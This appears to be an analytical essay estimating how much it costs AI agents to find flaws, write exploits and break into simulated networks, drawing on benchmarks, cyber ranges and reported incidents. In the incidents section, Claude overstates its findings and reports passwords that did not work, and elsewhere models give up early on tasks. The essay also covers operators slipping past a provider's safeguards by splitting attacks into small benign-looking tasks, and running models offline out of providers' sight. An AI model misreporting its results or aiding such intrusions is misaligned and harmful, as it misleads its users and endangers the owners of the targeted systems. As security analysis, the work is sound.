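A successful GPT-5.5 run cost $23, but the cost per working exploit was eleven times as much because it includes the 778 runs that failed. GPT-5.5 cost more per run than GPT-5.4 but much less per exploit, since it succeeded more than twice as often. This matches the invented example earlier, where doubling the success rate saved far more than removing the written reasoning.

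Opus 4.7's cost per exploit was a third of Opus 4.6's, but it wrote fewer than half as many exploits. In its traces, it often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Giving up quickly looks efficient on a set made up mostly of flaws that no model manages to exploit, but it doesn't help someone who needs an exploit for one particular flaw.

All these costs are for software with its standard protections off. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 on three, and the other four models on none. Dividing GPT-5.5's original spending by 21 gives nearly $1,500 per exploit, not counting the repeat runs. The protections, most of them many years old, thus made an exploit more than five times as expensive, a much larger effect than anyone could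 expect from removing the written reasoning.

Extra time mainly helped the stronger model, Mythos Preview. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past the two-hour mark and had not clearly levelled off by the end. Mythos Preview's results fit Heelan's claim that more tokens produce more exploits, whereas antirez's objection better describes what happened with Opus 4.6.

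The models also succeeded on different tasks. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. Including the six-hour runs, all the agents together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, so a single model's score understates what someone with access to several could do.

### A new flaw in QuickJS and the robbery of smart contracts

Both benchmarks use flaws that developers have fixed and publicly discussed. Heelan's experiment instead used a zero-day that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found in QuickJS. Heelan gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 six tasks, each pairing that flaw with a set of protections and a goal, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six tasks and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour.

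Each agent had ten runs. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, so ten would cost about $300. The hardest success took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. It cost about $50, or nearer $150 counting the parallel runs.

The agents had a harder job here than in ExploitGym's main test because protections were on and they had no published exploit to remember, but the program itself was much easier. Heelan estimates that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code and complexity of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and adds that the agents got past the protections through gaps that human exploit writers already use. Heelan expected models to manage the larger programs soon but would not say so for certain until someone had used the tokens to try it. That caution was justified for a few months. In May, GPT-5.5, a later model than the one that solved all six QuickJS tasks, could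 fully exploit only one of the 41 V8 flaws.

SCONE-bench measures success by how much simulated money an agent steals. Its targets are smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and pay out money by fixed rules. A flaw in one can let a stranger empty it. The agent must both find the flaw and exploit it in a local simulation. Cheng and colleagues updated the test with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

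The simulated takings of Anthropic's newest models are estimated to have been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models. I would not read this as a doubling of skill, because a few high-value contracts determine the total. Only two models could exploit one of these contracts, and only Mythos Preview could exploit another.

 Takings can double when a model cracks one more of them.

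The published results give the takings, $35 million, but not the cost of the runs. Eight attempts at each of 12 contracts make 96 runs. Even at the $204 per run that Mythos Preview averaged on ExploitBench, they would cost under $20,000, less than 0.1% of the takings. But every contract on the list had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. A thief starting from scratch would have to search a great many sound contracts to find a flawed one, and that search would account for most of the cost.

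### Scores since May 2026

Newer models have beaten all of these results. OpenAI published most of the scores below in September, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The figure for GPT-6 Cyber comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricts that model to authorized security researchers.

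| Model | ExploitBench | New V8 flaws, June–August 2026 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |

The score for Claude Fable 5.1 belongs to Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

An ExploitBench percentage is an average over the 41 flaws. In OpenAI's scoring, a flaw counts in full if any of five runs reaches code execution, and otherwise for the share of the 16 abilities that the model demonstrated. Astra's 100% therefore means that it ran its own code in all 41 tasks, though not always through the flaw it was given. In the spring, Mythos Preview had done so in about half of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so it ran its own code in fewer than 78.5% of the tasks.

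The new ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which began with 157 out of 898, because OpenAI ran an updated version with 869 tasks, kept the agents offline and set no time limit. Such changes can affect scores a lot. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original paper, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 25.95% for nominally the same model. It is safer to compare models that one company tested in the same way. In such a comparison, Astra beat its predecessor by 12 percentage points while writing substantially fewer output tokens.

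Some of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably comes from memory. OpenAI describes a run in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited a different published flaw in the same old version of V8. To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on them.

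The fall from 100% to 39% overstates the effect of memory, because the new test also requires the exploit to work in official releases of Chrome, and some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is also too low. OpenAI attributes it to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% under looser limits. Even compared with that figure, Astra exploited more than three times as many flaws that it could not have read about. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it.

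Irregular, an outside company, found a similar increase in work it did with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to OpenAI's account, neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### More and less written reasoning

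A direct test of whether internal search makes exploits cheaper would run one model twice with the same flaws, tools and budget, and let it write out its reasoning in only one of the runs. Comparing the number of working exploits and the total cost of each run would answer the question for that model. Neither the ExploitBench paper nor the ExploitGym paper includes such a comparison. Wang and colleagues ran nearly every model only at its highest level of reasoning.

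The closest published result is OpenAI's report that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench "even at the lowest reasoning effort tested". Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Long written reasoning was evidently unnecessary for these 41 tasks, at least when the model had five tries at each.

This doesn't show that Astra did the missing reasoning internally. A model on a low setting still writes some reasoning, and a model that remembers an exploit doesn't need to search for one, either in writing or internally. A perfect score at every setting also hides any effect of reducing the reasoning. The June–August flaws would be a better test because Astra failed on most of them, but the 39.0% is its best result at any effort, so it doesn't show how the score changes with effort.

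Newer models solve benchmark tasks with less text. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a program does without its source code, and its makers wrote the programs privately so that no model could have seen them. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. On ExploitGym, Astra's lead was especially large among short solutions. But the two models differ in much more than how they reason. Output tokens also include commands and exploit code, so the totals don't show which part shrank.

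Irregular estimated that a solved challenge cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra's higher success rate could account for most of the reduction. If both models had spent the same amount on each FrontierCyber challenge, solving 86 challenges instead of 34 would have cut Astra's cost per solved challenge to 40% of Sol's. Shorter runs would then explain only the remaining drop to about 33%. This calculation is rough because Irregular's estimate also covers its other tests, but it is consistent with the ExploitGym costs. The actual saving also depends on token prices. If Astra's tokens cost twice as much as Sol's, the cost per solved challenge would fall by a third instead of two thirds.

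ExploitBench compares runs in which the same model does different amounts of work. Prompts that told Mythos Preview to keep going raised the average cost of its runs by 46%, and it exploited two fewer flaws. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, its runs cost a fifth as much, and it gained limited access to memory on 20 flaws, up from 13. Both changes affected whole runs, including tool calls, and a difference of two flaws could be luck, but the results suggest that a longer trace does not necessarily mean a better search.

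### Cheap and open-weight models

In May, the cheapest models could not write exploits. On ExploitBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 each cost about 80 cents per run, triggered five or six of the 41 flaws, and never gained any control over memory. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.49 per run and gained limited control over memory on three flaws.

Attacks on websites need less of this skill. Lee and Brumley point out that exploiting a web application often takes a single step, without the long construction that a browser engine exploit requires. In late November 2026, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* compared models on 100 imitation websites and web services. The agents got no source code or hints, and a site counted as solved only if the agent completed all four stages of an attack on it.

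Claude Opus 5 solved 22 of the 100 sites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, solved 21, 17 of them on the first attempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 12, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. Hy4 Flash was the best value, solving nine at $1.24 each.

BB Arena also offers its test sites to AI companies as training material, so it benefits commercially if they seem difficult and realistic. It keeps the sites private, which stops models from memorizing the answers but makes the results hard for others to check. Refusals may also have lowered some scores, and solving an imitation site is not the same as breaking into a real one. Still, scores of 21 and 22 are nearly tied, whereas GLM-5.1 solved four ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157. For simple web flaws, an attacker may do nearly as well with a model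 that runs on private machines, where no provider can read its written reasoning.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the figures above include the human term in the cost formula. The researchers chose the flaws, built the old versions of the software and wrote the verifiers before the agents started. An attacker would have to do some of this work or pay an agent to do it. Most of the tests also ran with the providers' safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. The scores therefore describe what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would get much less out of them.

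In ExploitBench and ExploitGym the agent also starts with a known flaw, which removes the discovery stage. This matters less because agents often found other flaws themselves. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one, and GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of its 210. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying, and occasionally it abandoned the given flaw as unworkable and searched elsewhere. An attacker could use either kind of flaw, and counting both lowers GPT-5.5's cost per exploit from $259 to $148.

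But these were old versions of software, and the models may have read about some of their flaws. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is stricter because all but one of the flaws behind its 22 challenges are zero-days. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Heelan had argued in January that tests on old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of a model's ability to attack hard targets. He asked AI companies to publish how many tokens they had used on software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and how many exploits resulted.

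An exploit that passes a benchmark may also need much more work before anyone could use it. Lee and Brumley tested each exploit against a single fixed build of V8, but a real attacker may not know which version the target runs. They did not require the exploit to do anything useful after it gained control, to survive a restart or to evade security software. The protections in their tests covered the V8 engine, and a full browser adds more layers around it.

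Finally, nobody was defending the targets. An agent in ExploitGym can crash its target and ask for a fresh copy, and an agent in ExploitBench can submit attempts to the verifier as often as it likes. On somebody else's server, each failure could leave a crash report or log entry. Irregular tested evasion separately in a set of small challenges, where Astra's average success rate was 52%, compared with 100% in the challenges on finding and exploiting flaws.

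## Searches of real software and attacks on simulated networks

Benchmark tasks usually begin with a flaw that somebody has already found. In practice, an attacker searching real software doesn't know whether it has a flaw, or where, and one breaking into a network doesn't know its layout and can't practise on it first. Anthropic's searches of widely used programs in spring 2026 and the UK government's simulated company networks come closer to these conditions, and both have published costs. Most of the money in the software searches was spent on runs that looked in the wrong place. On the hardest simulated network, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run at a median cost of $168, but no security team was defending the network.

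### A thousand runs for one flaw

The most serious flaw that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD had been in the code for 27 years. Only one of a thousand runs found it, and the runs cost just under $20 each on average. By the cost formula, dividing $20 by a success rate of one in a thousand puts the cost of finding the flaw at about $20,000. The successful run itself cost under $50, but using that price as the cost of finding the flaw would assume that every run succeeds.

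Even the $20,000 estimate is uncertain because it rests on one success. If every run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a second set of a thousand runs would miss it 37% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding it, an operator would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. One success in a thousand runs is also consistent with true success rates from about one in 180 to one in 40,000, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000.

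The runs probably didn't all have the same chance of finding the flaw, though. Mythos Preview first scored the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and each run then concentrated on a different file, starting with the highest scores. The published totals fit two explanations. The model may spot the flaw almost every time it looks at the right file, in which case the other runs were needed only because nobody knew which file that was, and somebody who did know would pay about $50. Or the model may usually miss the flaw even in the right file, and the successful run was lucky.

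If the obstacle was locating the flaw, better scoring of files would save far more money than shorter reasoning. If the right file had been among the first hundred, the search would have found the flaw after spending about $2,000. Because a score is a single digit, a model could do this part of the search almost entirely internally. The trace would then show which files the agent read and in what order, but not why the model scored them highly.

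The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found the 16-year-old flaw, which automated testing and human reviewers had missed, and several others, three of which FFmpeg's developers fixed in version 8.1. Carlini and colleagues don't report that either search produced an exploit that takes control of a machine, so neither total can be converted into a cost per working exploit.

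Both programs publish their source code, but the method doesn't depend on that. Mythos Preview can reconstruct approximate source code from a finished program, and Carlini and colleagues used this ability, entirely offline, to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. A company that keeps its code secret therefore can't count on seeing such a search in its own logs.

The totals also leave out human work. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. In 198 reviewed reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Much of this expense comes from reporting flaws responsibly rather than finding them, so an attacker would not have to pay it. Setting up a search also takes little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model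 in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

### Exploits for new flaws and old ones

Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system used on servers. The exploit gives a stranger on the internet complete control of a server that runs a certain file-sharing service. The work took several hours, and nobody helped after the first prompt. An outside company had already shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The flaw was an easier target than most because the usual protections did not apply to the faulty code.

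A broader test suggests such results are rare. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. Mythos Preview took full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets, or about one in 700 runs, while Opus 4.6 never did. If each run cost $20, as on OpenBSD, each success would cost about $14,000. Carlini and colleagues don't give the actual price, which would be lower if the runs were shorter.

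The gap between the two models was largest in Firefox. Carlini and colleagues gave them vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, several of which may use the same flaw. The target was also only one component of the browser, and getting through the rest of Firefox's protections would require more exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes these as "181 usable attacks".

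Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on an earlier Firefox test that yielded two exploits, or $2,000 each. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Even if its attempts had cost ten times as much in total, each success would have cost about $220, with almost all of the saving coming from the higher success rate.

The success rate rises further when the model starts from known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 N-day vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrator access, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One exploit cost less than $1,000 and took half a day, and another, which combined two flaws, cost less than $2,000.

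More than half of the attempts succeeded, so an operator needs fewer than two attempts per exploit on average. If the average attempt cost between $1,000 and $2,000, a working exploit would cost at most $2,000 to $4,000. This is the same order of magnitude as the $1,400 per flaw that Mythos Preview's runs cost on ExploitBench. The two priced examples may not be typical, since Carlini and colleagues chose them to show what the model could do. Both also require an existing account on the target machine and a permission that most well-secured machines switch off.

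Searching for an unknown flaw in OpenBSD took a thousand runs, but known kernel flaws took fewer than two attempts per exploit. Most of the difference comes from having to find out where to look. Protections still matter once a flaw is found. Mythos Preview found a flaw in software for running virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit, as with the Linux flaws that outsiders could trigger over a network. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken protections that only make an attack tedious, but they expect protections that make a step impossible to hold up better.

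### An attack on a signature scheme

A model has also helped find a weakness in a mathematical method, whereas the searches described so far looked for mistakes in programs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers intended it to resist quantum computers and had entered it in a US competition for new standards, and it had survived two years of expert review. One researcher worked on the attack with Mythos Preview, which took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use.

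Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK was not in use, so the attack threatened no existing system.

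The $100,000 would have paid for 5,000 runs on OpenBSD, but a weakness in a widely adopted signature scheme would affect every program that used it. Such a search is the extreme case of spreading one cost over many targets. The warning about hindsight applies here too, because somebody choosing a scheme to attack would not have known beforehand that the search would succeed against HAWK, and the $100,000 covers only a project that succeeded.

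Anthropic's researchers also did more than write one prompt. Willison (2026) quotes messages they sent to the model during its cryptography work, which also covered a weakened version of the encryption method AES. In one message, they told the model that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. In others, they told it to keep the same target and to find something worth publishing. This resembles the early stopping that kept Claude Opus 4.7 from exploiting flaws in ExploitGym. A model that dismisses a problem as hopeless without saying so is also discarding options internally, and in this case a person had to reverse that decision before the search could make progress.

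### Models that anyone could already use

Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and reported that these organizations found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software within about a month. Other researchers got useful results with models on general sale. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 and several versions of Claude Opus to search operating-system kernels, Windows drivers, web applications and firmware (the software built into devices). For comparison, the finalists in a US government competition for automated bug-finding had found 18 zero-days in open-source software by August 2025.

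Bajaj and colleagues found about 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel alone. More than 20 have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the researchers were still reporting the others in October. Many of the others may not be exploitable. The models did only part of the searching in the kernel. They directed a conventional testing tool that tries huge numbers of inputs, and a special build of the kernel confirmed the results.

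One of the kernel flaws had survived more than four years of continuous testing. After the testing tool produced a crash, an agent took several hours to work out the cause. It then spent two days trying to turn the flaw into an exploit, but could not get past one of the kernel's protections until a human expert suggested an approach that used an unrelated part of the kernel. With some further guidance, the agent completed the exploit, which earned a $10,000 reward from Google.

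With Claude Opus 4.6, Bajaj and colleagues needed human expertise at critical steps to exploit complex flaws in a well-protected Linux kernel. They conclude that such work still requires that expertise, but Mythos Preview had already written nearly a dozen kernel exploits that combined two to four flaws without that kind of help. Their experience is therefore better evidence about the cost of using a weaker model than about whether experts are still required. The cost per working exploit should include the two days of failed attempts and the expert's time, which could easily exceed the difference in token prices. The strongest models seem less necessary for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

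### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

All of these searches except the cryptography ones ended with a flaw or an exploit on a private copy of the software. To get further, an attacker has to find their way through a network they have never seen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks and defences. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

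Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and The Decoder reports that results kept improving up to that limit. This supports Heelan's view that more tokens also help with attacks inside networks, which the QuickJS experiments could barely test.

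OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. gentic.news reported two successes in ten attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later gave three. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but a first success on a second range is harder to attribute to luck.

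AISI built the Zero Energy range over five months with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research systems are administered separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent's goal was to gain administrator control over the research systems, and it received no hints about how to do so.

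| Range | Results published | Model | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

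AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a rapid advance since April. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and it is the run in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This $50 was also chosen with hindsight, but it is less misleading than the $50 for OpenBSD because every run succeeded, so the formula needs almost no correction for failures. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate as low as about 78% plausible, and at that rate a solution would cost about $215.

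GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Here the better model mattered more than a bigger budget, as antirez would predict, but AISI doesn't rule out that Sol could have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. People spent five months building the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which corrects the popular claim that a model did in five hours what took people five months. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need to break into the network.

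Both Astra models did what AISI calls original security research. They proposed explanations for how the defended systems behaved, tested those explanations, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. The models are unlikely to have gotten their result from memory, because the network was new and had no intended solution.

It also means that much of the search happened through actions on the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price for input, that many tokens would cost $731, more than four times what AISI reports for the whole run. Most of the tokens were probably text from earlier steps that the model reread at a discount. If output cost $50 per million tokens, the model wrote at most 3.4 million tokens of new text, including its reasoning, which is less than 5% of the total. That text could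 still account for much of the bill, so these figures don't show how much internal search might save.

### A network with nobody watching

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. A set-up mistake also gave the agents access to internal systems from the start. They had no passwords, but they could skip breaking in through the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy therefore tested mainly what an intruder can do once inside the network. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

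The network was easier than a well-run company's in other ways too. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, old leftover systems or real users, which removed some ways in as well as some obstacles. The agents had no internet access, and AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve these results.

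The most important limitation is that no person or AI was responding to alerts, although the range ran automatic protection on its machines. An agent could spend 15 hours experimenting on the simulated company's network and lose only time and tokens when an experiment failed. On a real network, defenders could have noticed the same experiments and stopped the attack.

These limits help reconcile two judgements of the Astra models. OpenAI puts a model in its highest cyber risk category, "Critical", if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a general goal. A model can also qualify by producing exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems. AISI says its results support the rating, but Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of company networks,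 but not fully, because it lacked a protection and had an unintended way into its internal systems.

### Is live intrusion still harder to scale?

The argument that live intrusion scales badly is that intruders need skilled people to work on each network, and that every action they take there gives the defenders a chance to notice. The range results seriously weaken the first point. At the hourly rates Pesoli and colleagues assume for an expert, the 20 hours of human work in The Last Ones would cost between $2,000 and $5,000. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder range, for $168 without human help. Repeated for every target, this saving could far exceed that from a cheaper exploit. An attacker can also run many copies of a model at once but can't quickly hire many experts.

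The second part has hardly been tested, because nobody was there to notice the attacks. A recent exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives some idea of how much defenders vary. Its red team, a group that attacks organizations with their permission, used the same methods on two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organization caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. Staff at the other missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones, and nobody responded.

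GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, so a team that responded in twenty minutes would have many opportunities to interrupt it. But a quick response doesn't guarantee safety. In the CISA exercise, the red team eventually took over the main Windows systems at both organizations. At the one that never responded, the red team could even read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. Zero Energy may be a fairly realistic test for such an organization, because the unread alerts there offered little more protection than having no security team.

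The limited evidence on whether models are getting better at avoiding notice suggests little improvement, unlike the range results. In Irregular's small challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The gains were larger in simulated network attacks, where scores rose from 94% to 100%, and in vulnerability research and exploitation, where they rose from 85% to 100%. These challenges don't measure the chance of being caught on a real network, and GPT-6.2 Astra has no published score on the same set.

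Suppose, using invented figures, that a run costs $168 in tokens, defenders catch half of all runs, and getting caught costs the attacker $5,000 in lost access and equipment. On average, the attacker needs two runs per success and gets caught once, for a total of $5,336. Halving the token bill would save $168, or about 3%. If defenders instead caught only a quarter of runs, the total would fall to about $1,900. When getting caught is expensive, cheaper reasoning by the model does little to reduce the attacker's total cost unless it also leads to fewer or less conspicuous actions.

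GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took about a third as long as its predecessor's and cost about 40% as much. If it did this by choosing better experiments, it may also have taken fewer actions that a defender could log. It could equally have taken the same actions faster, leaving just as many log entries but less time to respond. Run time and cost don't show which happened, or whether any better choices came from written reasoning or internal search.

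## What observed attacks and incidents show

Real networks, unlike simulated ones, have owners who may notice an intruder, and real attacks leave records that someone may find later. The known cases include an operation in September 2025 in which an AI model did most of the hands-on work, and a campaign in spring 2026 that used an AI-assisted exploit for an undocumented flaw on real websites. Most known cases were discovered because a provider had records of how its model was used, or because attackers left a server or log file where others could find it. These cases provide little evidence about attackers who run models on their own machines.

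### A provider finds an espionage operation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

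People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it took. A person approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At that rate, one operator could in principle supervise more than 20 attacks at once. In Herley's account, most attacks don't scale because each victim requires individual work, and this would greatly reduce that work.

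The operators also had to check the model's claims, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The group's system could automatically confirm that an exploit had worked, but it had no equally reliable way to check the model's other claims. The group relied mainly on free testing tools that security staff also use and did little advanced exploit development, so the case is better evidence about the cost of operating inside networks than about the cost per working exploit.

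Anthropic could reconstruct the operation because the model ran on a service it controlled. The operators had claimed to be testing defences for security firms and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected their sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

The model's pace, which reached several operations per second, was part of the evidence that it was working largely alone. It also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Neither sign depends on the text of the model's reasoning, so both would still have been there if the model had searched internally.

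### Exploits that investigators attribute to AI

In May 2026, Google reported that it had, for the first time, found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit as a script that bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems over the web. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the campaign. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered it.

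Google says it has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the script, which contained many explanatory notes, followed a tidy textbook format and gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error of a kind that language models detect and conventional testing tools often miss. A human reviewer could have found it too. The exploit needed a valid password, so it was much less powerful than the browser exploits that brokers buy for millions.

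A provider's records can settle more of the question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The activist built a test set-up, then used the exploit successfully on at least four victims' sites. The whole campaign targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

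Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, that had set Claude to search for flaws around the clock. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. The system examined security products and network devices, wrote exploits for suspected flaws, tested them on lab copies and revised them until they worked. One part of the system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product and wrote working exploits for several families of devices. It also tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government organizations, though Anthropic doesn't say whether those attempts succeeded.

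The group did the search offline in a lab, so the makers and owners of those products had no sign of it in their logs. Anthropic could see it because the group used a hosted model. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had records of the search.

Google's May report describes similar interest among other states. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a model to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. The prompts show that the group was trying to build a stock of exploits, but not how many it built.

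### Familiar techniques with less labour

Exploits were a small part of the activity Anthropic described in September. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, usually got in with stolen login details. One intruder went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. None of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. This fits the view of Pesoli and colleagues that attackers take the cheapest reliable route.

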